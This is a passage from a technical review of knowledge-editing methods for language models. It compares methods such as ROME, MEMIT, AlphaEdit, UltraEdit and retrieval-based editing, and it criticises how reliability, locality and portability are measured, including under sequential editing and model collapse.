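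Reliability averaged 95.6% under the test common in editing research. Under ordinary question answering, it averaged 38.9% across the three models and 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat, the paper's headline figure. GRACE lowered the Llama-2-7b-chat average because its score fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, but the other five methods still averaged only about 46%, less than half the average under the usual test. Switching to ordinary question answering also cut average reliability to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, two older benchmarks on which the methods had looked nearly perfect, so difficult questions were not the main cause of the drop.

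Yang and colleagues identify four causes, and a short answer illustrates three of them. Suppose the target is "Rome, Italy", which a model might process as the three tokens "Rome", "," and "Italy", but the edit failed and the model would write "Paris, France" on its own.

The first cause is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier tokens while it answers. Suppose the target answer is "Rome, Italy" and the model first predicts "Paris". The tester replaces "Paris" with "Rome", and the model predicts a comma. Given "Rome,", the model then predicts "Italy", as almost any model would. Two of the three tokens match, so the failed edit scores 67%.

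Counting matching tokens inflates scores even without teacher forcing. For example, the wrong answer "Paris, France" scores 33% because it shares a comma with the target. In an ordinary test, a judge marks the whole answer right or wrong. Yang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Truncation hides a different error, in which the model gives the target answer and then goes wrong. Suppose the edit half worked, and the model writes "Rome, Italy, on the left bank of the Seine in Paris". The usual test cuts the output to the length of the target, leaving "Rome, Italy", and marks it fully correct. In ordinary use, the model continues until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker, and the reader sees everything. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel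 Prize and then kept repeating his name. In another, the target was "April 1st" and the model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

The remaining cause is that the usual test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, whereas real questions come with other text, such as instructions.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 of the questions. Each column in the table below adds one realistic condition to those before it, and the numbers show reliability in percent.

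| Method | Usual test | Instructions in the prompt | Model's own earlier tokens | Whole answer judged | Natural stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Natural stopping causes the largest drop in score for every method except GRACE, though the size of the drop depends on the other conditions. Without instructions in the prompt, natural stopping cut FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%.

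Some of this loss occurs mainly because the model keeps generating text after the right answer. With ROME, 78.3% of answers were right when judged up to the length of the target, but 55.6% were right when the model stopped by itself. A model that repeats Röntgen's name has in some sense learned the fact, but the lower figure better reflects what a user would get.

Developers also rarely need just one edit. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to the same model one after another (sequential editing), average reliability under ordinary question answering fell to 9.3% across six methods. FT-M scored 40.5%, and the other five averaged about 3%. Yang and colleagues describe 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but their scores produce that figure only with FT-M included.

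### What locality scores measure

A locality score should show whether an edit left other behaviour alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the common scores do this badly. One type checks whether the edited model's answer to an unrelated question still matches a dataset's reference answer, in full or token by token. Another compares only the probabilities of two answers. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, the model would pass a question about where the Louvre is if "Paris" were still more probable than "Rome".

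Reference answers can be a poor test of locality because the model may never have given them. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE before any edit. An unedited model has perfect locality by definition, but its answers agreed with the reference answers in only about 33% of cases. Even in those cases, it matched the full reference wording 0.5% of the time, because a strict match counts "MIT" as wrong when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

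Scoring token by token with teacher forcing is more lenient but hardly more informative. The unedited model scored 40.6% on questions where it agreed with the reference and 37.6% where it did not. A model can score almost as high without producing the right answer, because many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them.

The two-answer comparison is too lenient in another way. A model that now puts the Louvre in London would pass as long as "Paris" remained more probable than "Rome".

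Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original instead of with a dataset. The simplest version measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the first token after the question. This needs no reference answer and detects small changes. Some editing methods penalise changes to other behaviour, and Liu and colleagues report that scores of this kind track the strength of that penalty more closely than the older scores do. But the simplest version covers only the first token of the answer, so it can miss a change that appears later in a long reply.

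### Whether the consequences follow

Portability has been a weak point since researchers began to measure it. Cohen and colleagues called the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects, and built a benchmark called RippleEdits with six tests of them:

- **Logical generalization** applies rules to the edit, such as the one that puts the tower in Italy.
- **Compositionality I** combines the edit with facts about the new answer. The river that flows through the tower's city should now be the Tiber.
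- **Compositionality II** reaches the edited subject through another one, for example by asking which city has the best-known structure by Gustave Eiffel's company.
- **Subject aliasing** uses another name for the subject, such as "the Iron Lady".
- **Preservation** checks that a new answer doesn't displace others that are still true. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not remove his sister Tyka Nelson.
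- **Relation specificity** checks unaffected facts about the subject, such as the tower's height.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only test questions for which the model had known the underlying facts beforehand. Even with this favourable scoring, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. They handled aliases well, scoring at least 86.8%. They did much worse on logical generalization, especially for well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. On this test, ROME with GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

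Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and stated the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, but not when the fact was edited into its weights.

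Cohen and colleagues examined failures after ROME edits in three models. Each model repeated the old answer in at most 27% of these failures. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or made a new error. So the edits had usually disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

*MQuAKE* (2023) reached a similar result with questions that chain several facts together. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one set in the benchmark has 1,000 invented changes for each length from two to four steps, and another has 1,868 cases based on real changes over time. In *MQuAKE*'s tests of the real changes on GPT-J, every method except fine-tuning made the edits almost perfectly, but accuracy on the chained questions dropped well below the unedited model's. Having the model write out its steps raised the scores substantially. This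 fits the "Imagine that" result, since writing a step out also turns the edited fact into text the model can use.

A wrong answer to a chained question doesn't show which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore tests the edited step, the unedited step and the full question separately. It also separates questions that use the edited fact in the first step from those that use it in the second. This helps distinguish a damaged fact from a failure to combine two intact ones.

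These problems remained in 2025 and 2026. *ChainEdit* (2025) still treats logical generalization as the hardest kind of ripple effect. Recent scores on MQuAKE vary widely with the test. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sequential editing and let the models generate freely. After editing with AlphaEdit, a newer method from the same family as ROME and MEMIT, the model answered 13.9% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 1.1% for MEMIT. With the paper's own method, it answered 24.2% of two-step and 14.6% of three-step questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 69.1% and 36.2% of these correctly, judged by the original facts.

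Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report far higher MQuAKE scores. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scores 73.6% and their own method, CoT2Edit, scores 92.0% on a measure they interpret as multi-step ability. They use different models and take their measures from older editing research, so the gap between 13.9% and 73.6% doesn't show progress. The 92.0% also comes from a system that looks up the edited fact when it answers. Recent evidence still shows that when the weights are edited and the model generates text in the ordinary way, most consequences of the edit are missing.

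### Why models that reason first resist edits

Writing out steps can help a model apply an edit, but it can also bring back the old fact. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied this in models that take images and text, including Vision-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each answer. In one of their examples, the picture shows the UNAM Central Library, and the edit gives the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. Success is near-perfect under teacher forcing, because the test supplies the answer and the model writes no reasoning. When Vision-R1 generates freely, it identifies the real library in its reasoning and rejects the edit.

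Huang and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter score, grounded success, which requires both the new answer and reasoning that bases the answer on the edit. On Vision-R1, the editing methods scored 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower on grounded success than with teacher forcing. Part of the gap arises because grounded success counts a correct answer as a failure if its reasoning does not refer to the edit.

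Huang and colleagues describe three ways edits fail. In one, "structural collapse", the edited model loses the format that separates its reasoning from its answer. After fine-tuning, LoRA (a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices) or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept this format. They attribute this to the model's training, which heavily rewarded the format, and to the edits, which give later layers inputs they never received during that training. A model that loses the format can still retain the new fact. The fine-tuned model reached 65.8% grounded success on reworded questions.

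In "cognitive dissonance", the model's reasoning mentions the edit but then follows the picture instead. It is clearest with IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt. On Vision-R1, IKE's grounded success with a new picture of the same subject was 57.2% when the picture was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when the picture contradicted it. On LLaVA-1.5, an older model that writes no reasoning, the figures were 99.7% and 92.3%.

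Huang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning amplifies the conflict, but their results leave some doubt. IKE scored only 23.7% and 6.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, which also has no built-in reasoning stage. How strongly a model relies on its visual input and prior knowledge may matter as much as whether it reasons explicitly.

The last failure, "shallow internalization", affects models with and without reasoning. With Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE scored 91.2% on the original question and 0.2% on a rewording. Methods that changed the weights more deeply scored higher on rewordings, but on Vision-R1 these were the methods that destroyed the format.

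A likely reason for the resistance is that most edits train a model to give the new answer directly after the question. A reasoning model first writes a long passage, and any sentence in it can draw on associations that the edit did not change. Once the passage mentions the Seine and the Champ de Mars, the model is again likely to answer "Paris".

### Training a model to use its edits

Li and colleagues make a similar diagnosis for text models. Editing trains the model on correct earlier tokens, but in use the model has to continue from tokens it generated itself. EtCon, short for "edit then consolidate", is meant to close this gap in two stages.

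In the first stage, the model writes its own reasoning for a question, and a program replaces the final answer with the new one and discards reasoning that contradicts it. The developers then fine-tune selected MLP layers on these texts. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the model being trained gives to the target token at position $t$, divided by the probability that a reference copy gives to it. The loss simplifies to

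$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_t,\,1+\epsilon)\big].$$

Raising a token's probability lowers the loss only until $r_t$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. Beyond that point the token adds nothing to the gradient, which limits how much a single edit can change the model.

In the second stage, the model generates several complete answers to each question. A reward function scores each one for accuracy, format, absence of extra text, and agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. The model is now trained on text it generated itself, which is also what it continues from in use.

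After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, EtCon reached 73.5% reliability under ordinary generation, compared with 18.7% for AlphaEdit. Locality was 30.2%, down from 38.6% before any editing. The unedited model's score of 38.6% is another sign of the problem with reference answers. The second stage also raised reliability from 16.6% to 62.9% for FT-M, but only from 2.8% to 5.2% for an unedited model. Li and colleagues infer that the earlier edits had stored facts that the model failed to use.

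Another explanation fits the same numbers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes produces it, and the edit may only have made the new answer common enough for the second stage to strengthen it. Either way, the old facts persist. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, reliability on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 51.6%, and the model often gave the new answer and then immediately retracted it.

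CoT2Edit trains a model to reason with edited facts in general, rather than storing each new fact in its weights. Fu and colleagues had a language model write worked solutions to questions about edited facts, fine-tuned their models on these solutions, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the most similar edited fact and adds it to the prompt. On ZsRE, Llama-3-8B trained this way gave the new answer to 93.2% of the original questions and 92.1% of the reworded ones, with a locality of 73.1%.

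These are good scores for a complete system, but CoT2Edit, like IKE, puts the new facts in the prompt rather than the weights. Fu and colleagues also used the first 2,000 MQuAKE entries to create training examples, so MQuAKE is a poor test of how CoT2Edit handles unfamiliar kinds of question.

Huang and colleagues propose a similar repair for models that take images. Their system, also called CRANE, retrieves the edit and trains the model to follow it even when the picture disagrees. It reached 96.9% grounded success on such conflicts. On multi-step questions with a conflicting picture, the model used the edited fact in 96.9% of its reasoning chains, but only 40.8% of its final answers were correct.

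### Which other beliefs should change

All these tests of consequences assume that the right consequences are known, an assumption that Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) challenge in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Researchers often say that an edited model should stay logically consistent. Hase and colleagues argue that this makes editing a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a complete theory, so editing has no agreed standard of correctness either.

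Their main argument is that one sentence can be true in many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so a test question about Obama's nationality has no clear right answer. The same problem arises with questions about the history of Paris after the Eiffel Tower edit.

Two rational agents with different background beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit may be a sound inference from unusual beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked the model's background beliefs. An edit also usually comes without a source or context. A person who heard that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would ask who said so, and might reasonably refuse to believe it.

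A language model also may not have beliefs of the required kind. It may instead imitate the many people who wrote its training text, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Even if the model has its own beliefs, there is little reason to expect a few steps of training on one sentence to revise them rationally, because ordinary training never teaches a model to do that.

Much of this difficulty shrinks when the new fact is true. Claudia Sheinbaum really is president of Mexico, so a tester can look up what else changed when she took office instead of having to imagine it. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing models on events that happened after their training data ended. They also criticise the habit of testing edits that turn true answers into false ones. QAEdit avoids this by using edits that correct the models' wrong answers.

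Editing methods should still get the easy cases right, even though people disagree about the hard ones. Under any reasonable theory, a tower in Rome is in Italy, and many of the RippleEdits and MQuAKE questions are this simple. The lack of an agreed standard can justify leaving questions about the 1889 World's Fair out of a benchmark, but it doesn't explain why ROME scored 5.5% on the logical consequences of edits to popular subjects.

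Hase and colleagues also show that a tester can create a standard for judging edits where none exists. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world, in which some facts make others more likely. For example, a person's place of birth makes a particular citizenship more likely. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used it to calculate exactly how each probability should change after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently failed to match these values.

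This method works because the experimenters control the training text and therefore the background beliefs. The developers of a large commercial model cannot calculate such values for it, but they can make the request more specific. For example, an editor who cares about the history of Paris can specify in a second sentence whether the tower was moved.

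## What happens after thousands of edits

A developer who keeps a language model in service for a year may have to correct thousands of outdated facts. These corrections come up over months, so an editing method has to keep working on a model it has already changed many times. Most methods fail at this. In the QAEdit tests, reliability under ordinary question answering averaged 9.3% after 1,000 edits to the same model.

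Developers can make many edits in a batch or in a sequence. In a batch, the editor computes one update that has to satisfy all the requests, so it can balance the facts against one another. In a sequence, it applies one update after another, each to weights that earlier updates have changed, and it has to handle each request without knowing what will come next. Developers can also combine the two, for example by applying 200 batches of 100 edits in sequence.

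### MEMIT: many facts in one update

MEMIT extends ROME from one fact to a batch. ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly, and thousands of exact requirements on one matrix would soon conflict. MEMIT replaces the requirement with a second squared error. Let $K$ and $V$ again hold the keys and values that a layer should preserve, and let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold those of the new facts. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

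$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K-V\rVert^2+\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting $WKK^\top=VK^\top$, as in the derivation of ROME, gives

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\,(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1,\qquad C=KK^\top .$$

$R$ holds the corrections that the new facts need, and $C$ limits changes to the outputs for ordinary text. Multiplying $C$ by a constant has no effect in ROME, but in MEMIT it changes the balance between making the new corrections and preserving existing outputs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k=(0.6,\,0.8)$, MEMIT makes only half of the requested correction. Dividing $C$ by 9 raises this to 90% but changes other outputs more.

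MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring MLP layers so that no single layer has to change much. It first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. With five layers, MEMIT edits the first to close a fifth of the gap to that state. It then recomputes the hidden states and edits the second layer to close a quarter of the remaining gap, and so on.

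MEMIT's formula protects the model's behavior on ordinary text but has no term for earlier edits. If a developer applies it repeatedly, each batch can overwrite facts from earlier batches.

### AlphaEdit: writing where ordinary text does not

AlphaEdit adds protection for earlier edits and makes the protection of ordinary text stricter. MEMIT accepts some change to preserved outputs if the new facts gain enough from it, whereas AlphaEdit allows changes only along directions that the preserved keys do not use. If $Cu=0$ for some vector $u$, every preserved key is at right angles to $u$. AlphaEdit collects such vectors, at unit length and at right angles to one another, as the columns of a matrix $U$ and forms the projection $P=UU^\top$. This projection turns every preserved key into zero, so for any $\Delta$,

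$$(W+\Delta P)K=WK+\Delta PK=WK .$$

Within this limit, AlphaEdit minimises the error on the new facts plus two penalties. One is on the size of the change, with weight $\lambda$, and the other is on its effect on the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

In a real model, few directions are completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as unused if the preserved keys vary along it by less than a threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

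The projection also makes edits harder to write. Suppose all ordinary keys lie along the first axis. AlphaEdit can then use only the second component of $k=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the edit delivers a fraction $0.64/(0.64+\lambda)$ of the correction, or 39% when $\lambda=1$. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts from ZsRE and found that reliability depended strongly on $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, reliability was 86.6% when they applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model but 37.2% after they applied all the edits in sequence. With $\lambda=10$, it was 65.0% and 66.7%. The stronger penalty weakened each edit but helped earlier edits survive later ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored almost zero after a sequence of edits with either value of $\lambda$.

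### Model collapse

After enough edits, many models stop giving useful answers to any question, including questions unrelated to the edits. Researchers call this model collapse. Ren and colleagues tracked it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by making ZsRE edits one at a time, letting the model answer freely, and having another language model judge the answers. The table shows reliability in percent.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
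|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT failed with little warning. The point of failure probably varies between runs, because a MEMIT-edited model in another experiment in the same paper had already failed at 500 edits.

Collapse also destroys skills that the edits didn't target. Before editing, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. After ten ROME edits it averaged 50.7%, and after 100 it solved none. With AlphaEdit it still averaged 53.1% after 100 edits.

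### Lifelong normalization

UltraEdit takes a different approach to long sequences, which is to keep the size of its updates steady as the model changes. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, dispense with ROME's search for a suitable value. For each new fact, they run the model forwards and then backwards once. They record the hidden state $h$ entering a matrix at the answer's position, and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. They join the two vectors into $z=(h,g)$ and rescale each coordinate:

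$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, updated with every batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This step, called lifelong normalization, corrects for drift in the typical hidden states and gradients as edits accumulate. Without it, some batches would change the weights far more than others.

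UltraEdit then splits $\hat z$ back into $\tilde h$ and $\tilde g$, and sets the desired change in the matrix's output to $v=-\eta\lVert\tilde h\rVert^2\tilde g$, where $\eta$ is a step size. With one hidden state per row of $H$ and one desired change per row of $V$, the update for the whole batch is

$$\Delta=(H^\top H+I)^{-1}H^\top V .$$

Apart from the layout of rows and columns, this resembles MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix in place of $C$. Gu and colleagues justify the replacement by arguing that normalized keys have a covariance close to the identity. The argument is loose because UltraEdit puts the original hidden states into $H$, not the normalized ones, and because rescaling each coordinate separately does not remove correlations between coordinates.

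Their experiments support normalization better than this derivation does. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, reliability averaged 84.5% across three models. It fell to 36.2% without normalization, and to 1.1% with normalization whose statistics were no longer updated.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that early edits can help later ones. They ran the second half of a sequence of edits either after the first half or on an unedited model, and these edits succeeded more often after the first half. They explain this as a feedback loop in which each batch improves the estimates of the gradients' mean and spread. This keeps the updates bounded in size and nearly at right angles to earlier ones, so they interfere less. Because the updates are limited, the gradients drift slowly and the estimates stay accurate.

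The proof assumes that this drift fades quickly as edits accumulate, which is close to assuming the stability it is meant to explain. The true drift can't be observed, but Ma and colleagues report that the running estimates settled down in their tests. Their method, StableEdit, strengthens the loop by making warm-up edits of the same kind before the real ones and by using full whitening, which rescales the gradient's coordinates and also removes correlations between them.

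### A sparse memory for edits

UltraEdit still writes every fact into the same weights. MEMOIR, which Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) describe in *MEMOIR*, gives each fact its own small part of a separate memory. It leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and adds a second matrix $W_m$ of the same size, which starts at zero. If $a$ is the vector entering the layer, the output is

$$W_0a+W_m(m\odot a),$$

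where $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. An edit can change only those columns of $W_m$ where the mask has a one, so facts with different masks hardly interfere.

MEMOIR derives the mask from the prompt. It averages the activations over the prompt's tokens, subtracts their usual values, marks the largest entries, and shuffles the marks by a fixed rule. Without the shuffle, most edits would change the columns for the same few strong activations. Similar prompts still get similar masks because the rule is always the same.

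To answer a question, MEMOIR compares the question's mask with the stored masks of all edits. If the closest one overlaps enough, MEMOIR applies that edit's mask and the memory contributes to the output. Otherwise the memory stays off, and the layer works as it did before editing. Like GRACE, MEMOIR depends on recognising rewordings, and its store of masks grows with every edit. Wang and colleagues report that rewordings and unrelated questions produced clearly different overlaps. They tested the method on up to 15,000 edits made one at a time.

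### Why the reported results conflict

Results for the same method can vary widely. Gu and colleagues measured 74.3% reliability for AlphaEdit on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct after 20,000 ZsRE edits. In MEMOIR's tests, AlphaEdit reportedly scored 2% after only 7,000 edits, compared with 92% for MEMOIR.

The number of updates probably explains much of this gap. Gu and colleagues applied AlphaEdit in batches of 100, so 20,000 edits changed the weights 200 times. Wang and colleagues made 7,000 edits one at a time, so they changed the weights 7,000 times. Ren and colleagues measured 69.5% in a sequence of more than 1,000 single edits, which puts their number of updates between the other two.

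AlphaEdit's score also depends on the facts being edited and the model. In the same tests by Gu and colleagues, it scored 6.4% on FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify, again after 20,000 edits to the same LLaMA model. On Mistral-7B it scored zero on all three datasets in their main comparison. The settings may also explain why AlphaEdit scored only 18.7% in the EtCon tests, which let the model answer freely, after 1,000 ZsRE edits on a similar Llama model. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, changing $\lambda$ alone moved its score by almost 30 points.

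UltraEdit has been tested at a far larger scale. Gu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 2 million question-answer edits from the database Wikidata and applied 2 million of them to each of four models. Reliability on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was 83.5% after 2 million edits, compared with 85.7% after 20,000. These figures come from matching outputs against the target answer. They used a judge model only on ZsRE because of its cost, and did not use one after 2 million edits. They also tested general ability only up to 20,000 edits, and found almost no loss.

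UltraEdit's specificity score, which measures locality, rose from 68.7% after 20,000 edits to 78.1% after 2 million. This is hard to interpret, because more edits should not make unrelated knowledge better preserved. The larger run used more test questions, which may account for part of the rise. The model may also have learned the usual form of the benchmark's answers, which would raise scores on both edited and unrelated questions. UltraEdit clearly avoids the total collapse of ROME and MEMIT, but its figures at this scale don't show how often a user would get a correct answer.

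### The argument from weak directions

Ren and colleagues argue that editing weights is risky whatever formula is used, because hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A change that is small by ordinary standards can be very large compared with the usual variation along a direction where hidden states hardly vary.

To make this precise, they collect the hidden states of a layer for $n$ inputs, subtract the mean, and compute the singular value decomposition. It yields directions $u_k$ at right angles to one another, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ that measures how much the hidden states vary along it. Their typical size along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the relative change in that direction is

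$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt n\,|u_k^\top\Delta h|}{\sigma_k}.$$

In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100,000 inputs, the largest singular value was 194.1 and the smallest was 0.00000338. A shift of 0.01 is less than 2% of the typical size in the strongest direction, but over 900,000 times the typical size in the weakest.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. **Dimensional collapse.** Hidden states have some directions with almost no variation.
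2. **Small perturbations.** A single edit changes the weights so little that a linear approximation describes its effect on the hidden state.
3. **Stable directions.** The directions $u_k$ stay roughly the same during a short run of edits, so changes from different edits can be added up.

If all three hold and the edits push the same way, the distortion in a weak direction grows in proportion to the number of edits.

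The measurements support the first assumption only in part. The smallest singular values are tiny, but by the paper's measure of effective dimension, most of the layers examined in this model use more than 75% of the available dimensions. The measurements support the second assumption even less. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the change exceeded the typical size in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 5, which is hard to call small. The average size of the change was also the same for all three methods, 1.79 in layer 10 and 9.00 in layer 30. Three different updates should not produce the same averages, so some of the measured change may not come from the edits.

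The third assumption fails quickly under ROME, and this is the most suggestive evidence for the argument. The ten strongest directions in layer 30 stayed almost unchanged through ten ROME edits, with an agreement of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.27 after 20 edits and 0.03 after 50, and ROME's reliability collapsed over the same range. Ren and colleagues conclude that real damage can exceed what their formula predicts, because editing reorganises the directions.

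Across different numbers of edits, MEMIT and ROME were less reliable when the relative changes were larger (rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86). Both quantities change with the number of edits, so these correlations do not show that one causes the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20 and not statistically significant, although a single edit produced relative changes about as large as with the other two methods. A large relative change in a direction that later layers ignore would do no harm, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that the weak directions carry meaning. They call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that it does not rule out all weight editing.

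### Weight edits against retrieval

Ren and colleagues compared the weight editors with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). Like IKE, SCR stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. It finds them with a search and a filtering step. The table gives percentages after sequential editing on ZsRE.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
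| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| | GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| | SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| | GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| | SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR beat every weight editor in this comparison on all four measures. The gap is widest on portability, which fits the earlier finding that models work out the consequences of a fact better when it is in the prompt than when it is in the weights. Ren and colleagues also examined failed edits on the reasoning model, and in some of them the model started with the new answer but then reasoned to a different one. After an edit that named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure of Greek myth, the model began with "Dagobert?", rejected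 that answer, and gave the Frankish king Clovis I instead, which is neither the edited answer nor the true one.

The locality scores again depend on the dataset's reference answers, so even the unedited models score only 14.3% and 15.5%, and SCR can score higher than the model it started from.

Ren and colleagues also compared the edited models' answers to unrelated questions with those of the unedited model. After sequential editing, the answers were identical 100% of the time with GRACE, 67.2% with WISE, 46.0% with SCR and 1.3% with AlphaEdit. This test is strict, since a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. Even so, it partly reverses the earlier results, because SCR changes more unrelated answers than GRACE and WISE do, and AlphaEdit changes nearly all of them.

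Other details qualify SCR's lead. Three of the paper's five authors had devised SCR, and the comparison omits UltraEdit and MEMOIR. When Ren and colleagues made each edit on a fresh copy of Qwen3-14B, ROME reached 68.5% reliability and SCR 49.3%. In their tests on descriptions of events, SCR scored 53.0% on portability and AlphaEdit 14.2%. However, SCR received the original text, while AlphaEdit received separate facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it.

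A fairer test gave the edited models the same retrieved text. After the full ZsRE sequence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit with retrieval reached 81.9% reliability and 26.8% portability, compared with 84.4% and 46.4% for retrieval alone. The weight edits therefore did not improve reliability, and they made the model worse at reasoning from the text in its prompt. Models that had collapsed after editing with ROME or MEMIT still scored zero with retrieval.

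#### Time, storage and use

Retrieval-based editing adds facts quickly but slows down the model's answers. In tests with 1,000 edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a fact to SCR took almost no time, while each AlphaEdit edit took 14.07 seconds. SCR then needed 1.75 seconds per answer and AlphaEdit 0.83. At these rates, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits take almost four hours, and the model has to answer about 15,300 questions before its faster answers make up for that time. A faster editor would reach that point after fewer questions. Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit is more than seven times as fast as the previous best method and can edit a 7-billion-weight model on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

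Storage is a smaller concern at this scale. AlphaEdit does not enlarge the model. SCR's store of text grows with each fact, but SCR used about 31 gigabytes of graphics memory with both 100 and 1,000 facts. Finding the right fact gets harder as the store grows. When SCR retrieved only the best match, reliability was 80% with 100 stored facts and 76% with 1,000. Retrieving five matches raised these figures to 97% and 91%. Ren and colleagues did not test stores close to the 2 million facts in UltraEdit's largest run.

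Retrieval is usually the better choice for an assistant that runs on a company's own servers, because the assistant's facts change often, users ask about the consequences of those facts, and staff can inspect or delete an entry. Weight edits make more sense when the model has to work without a search component, as on a phone, or when it answers so many questions that the extra second retrieval takes matters more than the time spent editing. Of the two, only weight edits suit a developer who publishes the weights, because people who download them can leave out the store of corrections. That developer should apply the edits in a few large batches and test the model's free-form answers and unrelated skills after each one, since MEMIT's reliability fell from 71% to zero somewhere between 500 and 1,000 edits.

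## What it means for a model to forget

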